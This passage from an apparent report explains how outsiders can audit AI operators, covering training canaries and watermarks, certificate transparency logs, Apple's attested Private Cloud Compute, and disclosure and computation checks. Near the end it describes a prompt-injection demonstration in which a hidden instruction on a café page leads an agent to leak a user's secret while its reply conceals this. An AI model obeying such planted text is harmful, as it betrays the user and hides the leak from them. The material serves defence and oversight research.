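Cui and colleagues' question test needs only the model's answers, but ranking random strings requires log probabilities, which many services don't return. Even when a service returns them, scoring a chosen string can take extra work.

Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, hid a signal in ordinary wording instead. They picked 250 pairs of common words at random and had GPT-5 lightly edit 1,000 exam questions so that the words in each pair appeared together more often. After training a model on the edited questions, they had it write 20,000 questions and checked whether the chosen pairs appeared together more often than other pairs. Because the pairs were chosen at random, the false positive rate is known, as it is with random strings.

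At the 5% significance level, Huang and colleagues' method detected training in 58 of 60 runs on four models with two to nine billion parameters. A rival method from *Leave No TRACE* (2025) detected it in 36 of 60. When other text diluted the edited questions to 3.3% of the training text, the typical result for Huang and colleagues' method was still significant for all four models. At 0.7%, it was significant only for the two larger models.

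All these results come from fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a much smaller collection of text. Huang and colleagues did not test the initial training, where any one source makes up a far smaller share of the text. Someone who writes 1,000 words a day to a chatbot produces about half a million tokens a year, which is about 0.000005% of a ten-trillion-token collection.

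### Text planted in a chat

A chat is a worse place for a canary than a web page. When developers fine-tune a model on conversations, they often train it to predict only the assistant's reply, using the user's message only as context. In *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI tested how much this matters. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on banking questions, some of which had a four-digit code in the reply. In one of two versions, the user's message also contained the code.

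When the message left out the code, the model could produce it only by memorising it, and after 16 repetitions the typical code ranked first among all 10,000 possibilities. When the message contained the code, the model learned to copy it instead. After 64 repetitions, the typical code still ranked no better than about 4,350th once the researchers removed it from the message, hardly better than the 5,000th place expected by chance.

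An operator could therefore train on a chat many times without the model memorising a code that the user typed. A user might do better by writing the code in binary and asking the assistant to convert it. In a test on a model that reads screenshots, Schwarzschild and colleagues found that binary codes left a strong trace after enough repetitions. They did not try this on a real chat service.

Other text in the training data also affects whether a canary can be detected. In one small model, codes that appeared only twice were detectable when other codes appeared up to 64 times, but not when every code appeared twice. A user cannot see or control what else the operator trains on, so failure to find a canary is poor evidence that the operator left the chat out of training.

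Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that get good feedback. *Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026), a paper by Google researchers, tested whether an outsider could tell that this training had used private documents supplied by users. Planting random strings in the documents worked barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.54, so the researchers tried to teach the model a detectable habit instead. They put a rare marker in some documents, asked the assistant to add a distinctive pattern when it saw the marker, and gave better feedback when it did. They later checked whether the marker made the pattern more likely in answers about new documents.

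When 1% of the training examples contained canaries, this method detected 67% of the models trained on documents (uncertainty range 33% to 77%) and wrongly flagged 10% of the models that weren't. At these rates, if one operator in ten broke its promise not to use documents, only about 43% of the alarms would be correct.

Chen and colleagues set their alarm threshold using 50 models trained without the documents. A user has no such models for comparison, which is the same problem Zhang and colleagues identified in membership inference. Choosing the marker at random from many candidates and ranking it against the others could solve this, as it does for random strings.

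An organised group may be able to plant enough examples. Chen and colleagues cite reinforcement learning projects that used about 31,000 and 144,000 examples, so 1% would be 310 or 1,440. But the planted examples can only work if the operator keeps them when selecting training data, and the signal disappeared when they made up less than 0.1% of that data.

### Storage, human review and sale

Training is only one of the things an operator can do with a chat. It can keep the text for years without training on it, let employees read it or pass it to another company. Each needs a different test:

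| What happens to the text | What a planted item can reveal |
|---|---|
| The operator trains a model on it | A random string, made-up fact or habit may show up in the model, given enough copies |
| The operator stores it | Nothing, as long as the text stays on the server |
| Employees or contractors read it | Nothing, unless a reader acts on the item, for example by opening a unique link |
| The operator sells or leaks it | A unique email address may receive a message |

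People were using unique email addresses to find leaks long before chatbots existed. Someone gives a shop an address they use nowhere else, ideally with random letters so spammers cannot guess it. If a casino later writes to that address, the shop's customer data has probably reached someone else, though the message does not show whether the shop sold the data or a thief took it.

A user can plant a new email address in a chat in the same way. If a message arrives, a person or program has extracted the address from the conversation. But the leak may have come from the user's own browser, since some extensions secretly copy chats. If no message arrives, the user learns little, because a company that buys chats to study consumers has no reason to email the people mentioned in them.

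Planted text cannot show that an operator has deleted a chat. That would require evidence from the server itself, such as proof that it runs software designed not to retain data.

### What operators say about training

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a study of six US companies' privacy documents, found that all six used chats for training by default (Stanford University, 2025). Some kept chats indefinitely, and some let human reviewers read transcripts for training. Finding this out took a lot of reading, since OpenAI alone relied on at least six separate policies, according to the study.

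Developers' policies on training with user data also change. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator User Privacy* (2025) listed Anthropic as the only one of seven developers that did not train on users' chats by default. The other six included DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI. Anthropic changed its policy later that year. In July 2026, Google said it would also train by default on photos and other material that people upload through Search, though users can opt out, according to Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026).

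The table below summarises the terms for personal accounts. It draws on two undated guides, Tom's Guide's *I checked the privacy settings of every major AI chatbot* for Copilot and Meta AI and Bryme's *Three settings, three different meanings of "no"*, from a little-known website, for the others:

| Service | Training on personal chats | Exception or limit |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes, unless the user opts out | None listed |
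| Claude | If the user allows it | Safety review |
| Gemini | Depends on the activity setting | Human review can continue with the setting off |
| Microsoft Copilot | Yes, by default | The user can change the setting |
| Meta AI | Yes | No simple opt-out for US users |

Business customers usually get stronger promises. OpenAI does not train on their data unless the organisation opts in, and Microsoft says it does not train its foundation models on data from work accounts.

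Opting out of training does not necessarily shorten how long a company keeps a user's data. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, reports that Gemini keeps conversations for 18 months by default and some data for up to three years.

### What users could check

Users can check their account settings and save a copy of the terms to see whether the wording changes. ConductAtlas (2026) archived the training terms of ten AI platforms in May 2026, which makes later changes easier to prove. None of this shows whether the operator follows those settings.

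A group of users could test whether an operator honours training opt-outs by opening many accounts, opting out a randomly chosen half, and planting one secret canary in the opted-out accounts and another in the rest. If the next model recognised only the canary from the accounts that allowed training, this would be good evidence that the opt-out worked. If it recognised the canary from the opted-out accounts, the operator would have to explain how that text reached its training data. If it recognised neither, the test would be inconclusive, because it had not detected training even on the accounts that allowed it.

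The last result is the most likely unless the group is large. Suppose a model needs 90 copies to memorise a canary, as in BLOOM, and the operator trains on 1% of the chats it is allowed to use. The group would need about 9,000 conversations to get 90 copies into the training data, and another 9,000 from the opted-out accounts for a fair comparison.

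## Certificate transparency and public logs

Users have to plant text and look for traces of it because an operator's records are private. Website certificates used to pose a similar problem, since the companies that issued them kept the only records. A break-in at one of those companies in 2011 led to a system of logs that anyone can read.

### The DigiNotar break-in

A certificate is a signed statement that an encryption key belongs to a particular website. The organisations that sign certificates, called certificate authorities, are supposed to check that whoever requests one controls the site. Browsers and operating systems come with a list of authorities to trust. Any authority on the list can sign a certificate for any website, so an intruder who breaks into the least secure authority can impersonate any site.

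Hackers were active from June 17, 2011 in the network of DigiNotar, a Dutch authority on those lists. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach “Operation Black Tulip”* (Prins, 2011), an interim report by the security company Fox-IT, found that a single username and a weak password gave access to all of DigiNotar's certificate servers. The hackers issued 531 forged certificates, including ones for Google, Facebook and Skype.

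Someone who has a forged Google certificate and can intercept a user's connection can pose as Google, read everything and pass it on. The tool mitmproxy does this with the user's permission. In August 2011, browsers at about 300,000 internet addresses, more than 99% of them in Iran, encountered a forged Google certificate. Prins concluded that the hackers probably wanted to intercept private communications in Iran.

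DigiNotar found 128 of the forged certificates on July 19 and revoked them, but it kept the breach secret, according to Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011). The breach became public in late August, after an Iranian user posted on a Google forum that Chrome had warned about Google's certificate. Chrome had a built-in list of the authorities allowed to sign for Google's sites, a protection that most websites lacked.

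DigiNotar's own records did not contain that certificate, so nobody could tell how many others were missing. Browsers could check with DigiNotar's server whether a certificate was still valid, but the server normally returned "good" for any serial number it did not recognise. Browsers eventually blacklisted all of DigiNotar's certificates, and the company went bankrupt, according to CCDCOE's *DigiNotar (2011)*.

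### Signed promises

Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, proposed that browsers should eventually reject any certificate missing from the public logs. All three worked at Google. The system now works in four steps, as agwa.name's *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (2025) explains:

1. The authority sends the details of a planned certificate to several logs.
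2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the entry within a fixed time, typically 24 hours.
3. The authority puts these promises in the finished certificate.
4. The browser checks the promises when it connects to the website, and refuses to load the site if there are too few.

Someone who breaks into a certificate authority can still sign a forged certificate, but browsers will reject it unless the intruder also submits it to public logs, where the website's real owner can find it.

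Chrome requires two promises for a certificate valid for up to 180 days and three for a longer one, and they must come from at least two log operators (Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*). It has required logging for all certificates issued since May 2018. Apple has its own version of the rule, and Firefox began enforcing one on desktop computers in February 2025 (Keeler 2025, *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*). Chrome stops enforcing the rule if its list of logs hasn't been updated for 70 days.

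### How the hash tree works

Someone has to be able to check that a log keeps its promises without downloading every entry. Each log therefore arranges the hashes of its entries in a tree. In a log with eight certificates, d0 to d7, a program first hashes each certificate to get h0 to h7. It then joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, remains:

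```
                 root
         h0123          h4567
       h01   h23      h45   h67
      h0 h1 h2 h3    h4 h5 h6 h7
```

Changing any certificate changes the root, which the log signs and publishes. To prove that d2 is in the tree, the log supplies three hashes: h3, h01 and h4567. The person checking already has d2 and can do the rest:

h2 = H(d2)

h23 = H(h2, h3)

h0123 = H(h01, h23)

root = H(h0123, h4567)

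If the result matches the signed root, d2 is in the log. This is called an inclusion proof. To fake one, the log's operator would need to find two different inputs with the same hash, which is computationally infeasible.

Each additional hash in the proof allows for a tree twice as large. Three hashes are enough for 2³, or eight, entries, and 30 are enough for 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. Each hash takes up 32 bytes, so the proof for a log of about a billion entries is tiny:

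30 × 32 bytes = 960 bytes

A consistency proof shows that a log has only added entries. Suppose the log had six certificates yesterday and has eight today. It supplies h0123, h45 and h67, and the person checking calculates both roots from them:

Yesterday's root = H(h0123, h45)

Today's root = H(h0123, H(h45, h67))

If both computed roots match the ones the log signed, the first six entries are unchanged and in the same order. If the log had altered or removed one of them, it could not supply hashes that produced both roots. The person checking only needs to have kept yesterday's root, not the certificates.

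### Browsers, monitors and owners

The proofs do not show whether a certificate is legitimate. A browser can check the promises, but not whether Google requested a particular certificate. Only the website's owner can reliably recognise a certificate that should not exist, and only after finding out about it.

Most domain owners rely on a monitor, a service that copies the logs and searches them for its customers' domains. The copies take a lot of storage. The monitoring company SSLMate had a 51-terabyte database of log contents in December 2025, according to agwa.name. Monitors also have to keep up with technical changes. In *Discussion*, a message from Chrome's certificate transparency team, DeBlasio (2025) noted that monitors without support for a new type of log would miss certificates recorded only there.

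The logs helped expose improper certificates from Symantec, which then had about 30% of the market. In 2015, after Google reported an unauthorised certificate for google.com, Symantec disclosed 23 test certificates it had issued without the domain owners' knowledge. Sleevi (2015) wrote in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* that Google found several more using only the logs and "a few minutes of work". Symantec looked again and found another 164, covering 76 domains, plus 2,458 certificates for domains that nobody had registered.

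Symantec fired three employees, according to Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, and Google required it to log all its new certificates from June 2016. A further Google investigation began with 127 suspicious certificates and grew to at least 30,000 (eWeek's *Google Threatens to Distrust Symantec SSL/TLS Certificates*). Symantec insisted that only the 127 were suspect. Browser makers still agreed to phase out trust in its certificates, and in 2017 Symantec announced the sale of the business to DigiCert for $950 million plus stock (Terms.Law's *Google Will Reject Symantec's SSL Certificates* (2017)).

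The logs were only partly responsible for this outcome. Mozilla's list of Symantec's failings also includes poor audits and partner companies that issued certificates without the required audits. A log could not have revealed these problems, because a certificate issued after a careless identity check looks the same as one issued after a careful check.

### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

The internet company Cloudflare runs a service at the address 1.1.1.1 that looks up the numerical addresses of websites. A device using the encrypted version has to verify the service before it can look up any names, so the service's certificate lists 1.1.1.1 itself. An attacker who had another valid certificate for 1.1.1.1 and could intercept a user's traffic could send the user to fake websites or record which sites they visited.

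Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission between February 2024 and August 2025. One named its owner as "TEST D.D.", and most of the domains listed alongside 1.1.1.1, such as test1.hr, were not registered. Fina said that the certificates were for internal testing and that someone had entered the addresses incorrectly. It revoked five within 33 minutes, but the other seven lasted from about nine days to more than three months.

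All twelve certificates were in the public logs, yet they drew no public attention until September 1, 2025, when someone posted about them on Hacker News. Cloudflare then received two reports through its programme for reporting security flaws and misjudged both. *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025), posted to a Mozilla mailing list on September 3, described three certificates that were still valid. Cloudflare started investigating that day, and Fina had revoked the remaining certificates by the next morning.

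Cloudflare runs logs itself and sells a service that includes certificate monitoring, but it gave three reasons for missing the certificates:

- Its system did not send alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses.
- It had not set up enough filtering, and it had too many certificates to review by hand.
- Because of all the unnecessary alerts, it had not turned on alerts for all its domains.

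Alerts about routine renewals caused a similar problem for Cloudflare's customers. Yang and Nakarikanti's *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* quotes one who had turned off the alerts on every site and wrote, "I wasn't even actually reading them by the end". The alerts were accurate, but almost all of them concerned legitimate certificates, so they had much the same effect as the false alarms that Axelsson studied. Cloudflare now sends no alerts about certificates that it issued for the customer, which it recognises by a hash of the public key recorded before the certificate reaches a log. Without such filters the problem would get worse, because the maximum lifetime of a certificate will fall to 47 days by 2029 and each site will then need at least eight a year.

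Chrome, Firefox and Safari did not trust Fina, but Microsoft did. The security blog Unmitigated Risk (2025) explains that the risk therefore fell on users of Edge and other programs that rely on Windows' list of authorities. Fina had only about 200 unexpired certificates at the time but, like DigiNotar, another small authority, it could still vouch for an address that millions of devices use.

Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates, though it said it could not see some kinds of interception. Fina said it had destroyed the private keys, but Cloudflare could not verify this. After Zhang's report, other people searched the logs and soon found more suspicious Fina certificates, including one for 2.2.2.2, an address assigned to Oracle. The evidence had been public all along, but logging certificates only helps detect problems if someone checks the logs.

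It was also lucky that Fina's certificates were logged. Most programs that look up addresses do not require certificates to be in a log, so the certificates would have worked in some of them anyway. Chrome's rules have since become stricter, and DigiCert notes that they require authorities to log all their certificates, not only those meant for browsers, by June 15, 2026. But Chrome did not trust Fina, and authorities that Chrome does not trust do not have to follow its rules.

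### When a log shows two histories

In a split-view attack, a dishonest log operator could keep two trees, showing the victim's browser one that contains a forged certificate and showing monitors one that doesn't. Both trees would have valid inclusion proofs and could grow without failing a consistency check, so the forgery would stay hidden from the website's owner.

The attack fails if people compare the signed roots they have seen. Two roots from the same log that cannot belong to a single history prove that the log's operator cheated, and the operator cannot deny having signed them. Laurie and colleagues expected browsers, monitors and others to exchange roots routinely, which they called gossip, but left the details for later. Browsers never adopted a general system for this. One difficulty is privacy, because a browser that queries a log about a certificate reveals which website its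 user is visiting.

Chrome relies on other defences. It requires promises from two log operators, so an attacker would normally need both to cooperate, as well as a certificate authority. Chrome has also audited these promises since 2021, according to *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy* (Ristić, 2022). Some copies of the browser report a sample of the certificates they encounter, and Google checks that these are in the logs. Google also runs a monitor that checks whether logs include the certificates their operators promised to include and whether the logs' trees are consistent. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) says Google's engineers aim to respond to problems within 24 hours.

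These defences make a split view risky but not impossible, since the sample could miss an attack on a few people. *CTng* (Kong, 2026) argues that the system is still vulnerable. Much of the protection also depends on Google, which makes the browser, runs some of the logs and has its own certificate authority, which issued about 9% of current certificates.

A planned redesign would involve more outsiders. Under *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2025), a draft standard from an IETF working group, each authority would log everything it issues, and other organisations, called cosigners, would check the log and sign its roots. An honest cosigner would sign a new root only if it were consistent with the last one it signed. If browsers required signatures from seven of ten cosigners, two conflicting roots would need 14 signatures between them, so at least four cosigners would have to sign both.

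The main reason for the redesign is that quantum-resistant signatures are much larger than current ones. Google has been testing the redesign with Cloudflare and plans to start the first public version in early 2027 (Google, *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS*, 2026). Ristić warns in *Web PKI Reimagined with Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026) that the change will make the system much more complicated.

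### What an AI log could record

An AI operator could keep a similar public log of its system prompts, model versions and policies. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction that limited Claude Code to 25 words between tool calls, and explained it a week later. Such a log would have let customers find the instruction on the first day. It would not have revealed a bug that cleared Claude's old reasoning, because a log can contain only what the operator knows and records.

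| Item in the log | What a reader could discover | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Program on the user's device | A special version sent to one person | What the operator's server does |
| System prompt | An instruction to favour a sponsor | Whether the server uses that prompt |
| Model version | A change that the operator did not announce | Whether that version wrote the answer |
| Privacy or training policy | A quiet change of wording | Whether the operator follows it |

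A log works best for things that users receive, because they can compare their copy with the public record. Since 2019, the standard tool for downloading packages in the programming language Go has checked them against a public log by default. If the program that runs an AI agent were in such a log, and customers' devices refused versions that were not, an operator could not secretly give one customer a version that left entries out of the agent's transcript. Someone would still have to read the logged code to find such a change.

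Signed models offer similar protection to people who download them. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released the first full version of a tool for signing models. The chipmaker Nvidia had begun signing the models in its own catalogue the month before. The tool hashes each of a model's files and signs the list of hashes, so a user can detect any file altered since the developer signed it. It can also record the signature in a public log. The signature does not show that the model is safe, and it does not help someone who uses a model on another company's server.

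System prompts on a server are harder to verify. Anthropic has published the prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024, but Willison noted in 2025 that the published text left out the instructions for tools such as web search. xAI began publishing prompts for its chatbot Grok on the code-sharing site GitHub in May 2025, after an unauthorised change made Grok bring up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations.

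In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X. Readers of its published prompt had noticed a new line telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, and xAI removed the line. But xAI later blamed a software update that had restored older instructions for 16 hours. Although the published prompt gave the public a useful lead, only xAI could say which instructions Grok had received.

A company can also rewrite the history of its own GitHub page. A public log would prevent this as long as outsiders kept the log's old root hashes, but the operator could still log one prompt and use another. A browser receives the logged certificate itself and can reject it if it lacks valid promises from logs to include it. A chatbot user receives only an answer, usually through an app or web page the operator made.

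The operator could attach a signed statement of the prompt's hash to each answer, and a program on the user's device could look for that hash in the log. The statement might be false, but if an employee later leaked the real prompt, users would have signed evidence that the operator had misled them. This would make lying riskier for an operator that cares about its reputation.

Users can also test whether a chatbot's answers fit the published prompt. With an open-weight model, a user can run a trusted copy with that prompt and compare its answers with the service's, as in Model Equality Testing. With a closed model, the user could try the same comparison through the operator's API, but the API and the chatbot may differ in other ways. Asking the chatbot to repeat its instructions gives poor evidence, because the model may make them up and the operator can tell it to recite the published version.

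Such tests can easily miss an instruction that applies only to certain subjects. If a hidden instruction affects one question in 1,000, a test with 500 randomly chosen questions would miss it about 61% of the time.

To prove which prompt it was using, an operator would need to provide evidence from the server itself. Apple tries to provide evidence of this kind for its private AI servers by logging their software and having each server prove to the user's device that it is running the logged software.

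## AI servers that prove to the user's device what software they run

Private Cloud Compute, which Apple introduced in 2024, handles requests that are too demanding for the models on an iPhone or Mac. It relies on remote attestation, a hardware-signed statement of what software a computer is running. The user's device checks this statement and sends a request only if the check passes.

Apple can't use end-to-end encryption for cloud AI requests, as it does for iMessage, because a model has to read a request to answer it. Cloud AI operators usually just promise not to keep the data. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* points out that outsiders generally can't verify such a promise and that an operator can break it by accident. For example, an engineer looking for a fault might record thousands of requests.

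### How a phone checks a server

Each of Apple's own servers has a Secure Enclave, the same security hardware as an iPhone, which holds private keys and prevents anyone from copying them. A request goes through five steps:

1. When the server starts, its hardware allows only software that Apple has signed and computes a hash of that software, called a measurement.
2. The hardware signs an attestation that links the measurement to the server's public key.
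3. The phone verifies the attestation and looks for the measurement in a public log of Apple's software releases.
4. If the measurement is in the log, the phone encrypts the request and uses the server's public key to lock the key that opens it.
5. The server unlocks that key with its private key, answers the request and deletes the data.

A server running unlisted software can't read the request, because the phone never gives it a usable key. The equipment that distributes requests among the servers can't read it either.

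The measurement would be of little use if someone could change the software after the check. Apple therefore left out the tools engineers normally use to log in to a server remotely, and the hardware blocks extra code from loading. Only certain predefined records and statistics can leave the server. The key that encrypts the server's storage changes at every restart, which makes any leftover data unreadable.

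Apple also tries to stop an attacker who controls one server from directing a particular person's requests to it. A relay run by another company hides the device's internet address, and single-use credentials show that the device is authorized without identifying its owner. The device encrypts each request for only a small group of servers. If that group were ten servers out of 1,000, one compromised server could decrypt about 1% of requests, and the attacker could not choose whose requests those were.

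Apple's log resembles the certificate logs, so Apple can't remove a release without leaving evidence. But Apple has up to 90 days after logging a measurement to publish the software itself, so a phone may trust a release for weeks before outsiders can inspect it. Once the software is out, researchers can run a slightly modified version on a Mac and look for flaws.

Most of this happens without the user noticing. If the phone finds an inconsistency in the log, it shows an alert, which Apple says probably means an outage or a connection problem and only very rarely an attack. Blocking the request inconveniences the user little, even when there is no attack. According to Apple's privacy notice, users can also turn on a report that lists the requests their device has sent to Private Cloud Compute, and export it as a file.

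### Apple's software in Google's data centres

In June 2026, Apple announced that some of its new AI features would run on NVIDIA graphics processors in Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that these servers also use Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. Apple continues to run its own servers alongside them, according to InfoQ (2026).

The change affects whom users have to trust:

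| What the user relies on | Apple's data centres | Google's data centres |
|---|---|---|
| The program that checks the server | Apple | Apple |
| Approval of the server's software | Apple | Apple |
| The hardware behind the attestation | Apple | Intel, NVIDIA and Google |
| Control of the building | Apple | Google |

More companies can now make a mistake that exposes data, but Apple no longer controls every part of the system. For any component that could leak user data, Apple requires the attestation to depend on hardware from at least two independent companies, so a flaw in one company's chip should not be enough to fake the attestation. Apple also keeps an append-only record of all the Google hardware in the system to guard against tampered machines.

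*Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) says that Apple and Google developed open-source software for the machines that host the service, so that outsiders can inspect it. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview, so people who used the preview early may not have had all of them.

### What other operators offer

Google's Private AI Compute aims to give phone users the privacy of on-device processing while running larger models on Google's servers. The security company NCC Group began reviewing it in spring 2025, according to its *Public Report* (2025). NCC Group examined the overall design and selected components, and the full report (NCC Group, 2025) notes limits in how thoroughly it covered some of them. Google called the audit a foundational step and left deeper independent verification for later, so at launch users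 had to rely heavily on the auditor.

Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) describes a memory that Google added to Private AI Compute in September 2026. The memory persists on the server and works across a user's devices. Storing data this way requires a different guarantee from Apple's promise to delete everything after each answer. Users need to know who can unlock the data, as well as what software processes it.

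OpenAI promises some API customers that it will not retain their prompts or the model's answers. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews an addition called Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for misuse across several conversations. OpenAI would receive only the type and severity of a problem. The customer would store the conversations or hold the keys that encrypt them.

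Holding the keys protects stored conversations, but software still has to read them to look for misuse. In its announcement, OpenAI did not describe an attestation that customers could use to check that software, though it promised a technical paper in September. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that works on private infrastructure, discusses attestation in *Improving Safety with Privacy* as one of several possible safeguards and calls the subject an open area of exploration.

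Anthropic, by contrast, requires business customers using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to let it keep their data for 30 days, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). An attestation could not show that the data was deleted after each answer, because these terms allow Anthropic to keep it.

Microsoft's Azure AI Confidential Inferencing runs on hardware that supports attestation, so a customer could in principle check what software the service runs. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) mentions similar efforts at OpenAI and Anthropic. Researchers have built *OpenPcc* (2026), an open-source prototype that uses commercially available Intel and NVIDIA hardware, so other operators could adopt the same approach without designing their own chips.

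### What researchers found from users' devices

In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026), Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues analysed Apple's software on a Mac and an iPhone and sent their own questions to the service. They confirmed that both devices follow the published protocol. In their tests, proofreading stayed on the device, but summarising a text or an email used the servers. The device chose between the two without telling the user, and it had no setting to keep every request local.

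To test whether the service retained earlier requests, the researchers wrote a chat program that sent each question without the earlier conversation. The answers did not depend on previous requests. The opposite result would have been strong evidence against Apple's claim that it keeps no data, but this one is weaker evidence for the claim, because a server could store requests without using them in later answers. Dittmar and colleagues note that cryptography alone can't make a server delete users' data, so users depend on its software to do so.

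The servers did not behave exactly as Apple's documents and published code suggested. Some checks on the credentials that devices use to gain access were missing or inactive. The reported weaknesses did not reveal the contents of other people's requests, but they show that reading the published code is not enough to know how the live service behaves. Apple acknowledged the reports and clarified its documentation but did not change the protocol or the checks.

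Outsiders also can't match the published code to the software on the servers, because Apple publishes only part of its source code and its builds are not reproducible. When a build is reproducible, anyone who compiles the source code gets exactly the same file and can compare its hash with the one in the log. Researchers can inspect Apple's compiled programs, but these are much harder to understand because they lack the names and comments found in source code.

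This kind of inspection does find problems. For example, Apple paid an outside researcher $150,000 for reporting a flaw in Private Cloud Compute (Amir, *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability*, 2026).

Apple also commissions outside audits of how it prepares and protects the servers, but it says these audits did not evaluate the performance or integrity of its AI services.

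Attestation can be better evidence of which model is running than statistical tests of its answers, because Apple protects the model's files the same way it protects the rest of the software. But attestation does not show how well the model works. When Dittmar and colleagues gave Apple's model a standard knowledge test using Apple's 2024 method, it scored noticeably lower than Apple had reported. They thought differences in setup most likely explained the lower score, but could not rule out that Apple had tested a slightly different model.

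### Two approved programs and one photograph

In September 2026, Apple announced Apple Reference Image, a system for proving that a photograph came from a real iPhone camera. The phone sends the raw image to Private Cloud Compute, which checks the camera's signature and produces the finished picture. In *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, Husain and Nguyen (2026) asked whether attestation could prove that the server had not also learned from the photograph.

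Husain and Nguyen wrote two programs that resize a photograph and return it as a JPEG file. One kept nothing, while the other also made a 64-by-64-pixel version, performed one step of AI training on it and saved part of the result. They put the measurements of both programs in a simulated log of approved software, then had a simulated user device check them.

Both programs passed the checks and returned identical files for all 27 test photographs. When the researchers took the data-keeping program out of the log, the device rejected it, so the checks were working. The tests ran in a local simulation, not on Apple's servers.

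The saved data was a gradient, a list of numbers showing how training would adjust the model. In the simple model that Husain and Nguyen used, each number in the list was a pixel's value multiplied by the same factor, which the program also saved. Dividing by that factor recovers the pixel:

pixel value = weight gradient / bias gradient

If the weight gradient is 0.12 and the bias gradient is 0.2, the pixel value is 0.6. The small image has 64 × 64 pixels with three colour values each, or 12,288 values. At four bytes per value, its gradient takes about 48 kilobytes. Husain and Nguyen rebuilt all 27 small images with almost no error.

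This calculation works only for certain models trained on one image at a time. A dishonest program could more easily save the photograph itself. The gradient is still a useful example because an operator might say that it deletes all photographs and keeps only training data, which in this case contained the image.

The experiment shows the difference between proving which program runs and proving what it does, a distinction Husain and Nguyen trace to a 2004 paper by Haldar, Chandra and Franz. An attestation identifies a program, but someone still has to study the program to find out whether it keeps data. The Trusted Computing Group, a standards organisation, notes in *Attestation in the age of AI* that a log does not guarantee that anyone has studied the program. The twelve improper certificates for 1.1.1.1 were likewise in public logs for months before they drew attention.

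The simulation left out some of Apple's protections. Husain and Nguyen approved both programs themselves, and nobody inspected them. Apple would have to publish such a program, so a researcher might spot the code that saved the data. The program would also have to get around Apple's limits on storage and outgoing records. The result shows that attestation alone can't prove deletion, but it doesn't suggest that Apple keeps people's photographs.

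Husain and Nguyen recommend giving the photo program only temporary memory and blocking its outgoing connections unless independent reviewers approve them. Reviewers could check these restrictions more easily than they could prove that a large program never learns from a picture.

Steering is harder to rule out. An operator could prove that the server uses a particular system prompt by including the prompt in the measured software and publishing it in the log. But if the operator had trained the model to favor a sponsor, reading the code and the prompt would not reveal it.

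### Recording every disclosure

An AI agent often has to send information outside the protected server, for example to search the web or book a hotel. Shiina and colleagues propose CORDE, a system that records each of these disclosures. Before any user data leaves, the agent's software must log exactly what will be sent, to whom and why. The software sends the data only after a separate protected service confirms that the entry is in the log.

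In one demonstration, a user told an agent a secret and asked the agent not to share it. The user later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to send the secret to another address, and the agent did so. Its answer gave only the opening hours, but the log recorded the secret and the address it was sent to. CORDE gave the user evidence of the leak but did not prevent it.

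The operator could try to hide a disclosure by showing the user a different log, as in a split-view attack on certificate logs. CORDE prevents this by tying the agent's software to one log, which has its own signing key. The user's device verifies this link before sending any data. When the user later reads the log, the device checks that the entries are signed with that log's key.

Logging added only 0.44% to the time an agent took on a set of tasks in which it often used outside services. CORDE's assumptions matter more than this delay. It relies on sound hardware, and someone has to verify that its code logs every disclosure, though an automated check helps. An operator could also log data in a hidden code that users do not recognise. Shiina and colleagues assume that the operator would avoid this because the log entry would remain as evidence, which makes their operator much like Aumann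 and Lindell's covert party.

CORDE would require an entry if a program saved a photograph's gradient where the operator could read it. But Shiina and colleagues do not consider programs that combine data from several users, as ordinary AI training does, or what recipients do with the data afterwards.

### Checking the computation itself

Attestation shows which program is running, but a user may also want proof that a particular answer came from the advertised model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes AFTUNE, a system for spot-checking the model's calculations. A language model processes a request in a series of layers, each passing its results to the next. AFTUNE groups these layers into blocks, and the operator gives the customer hashes of the results entering and leaving each block.

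The customer later picks some blocks at random. Protected hardware on the operator's side repeats those calculations and compares the results. The customer never sees the model, and the protected hardware never has to hold all of it at once. As in Aumann and Lindell's protocol, the operator must commit, here by supplying the hashes, before it learns what the customer will check.

Suppose a model has 20 blocks and the operator falsifies one of them in every answer. Checking one random block catches it 5% of the time. After one check on each of 60 answers, the chance of catching it at least once is:

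1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95

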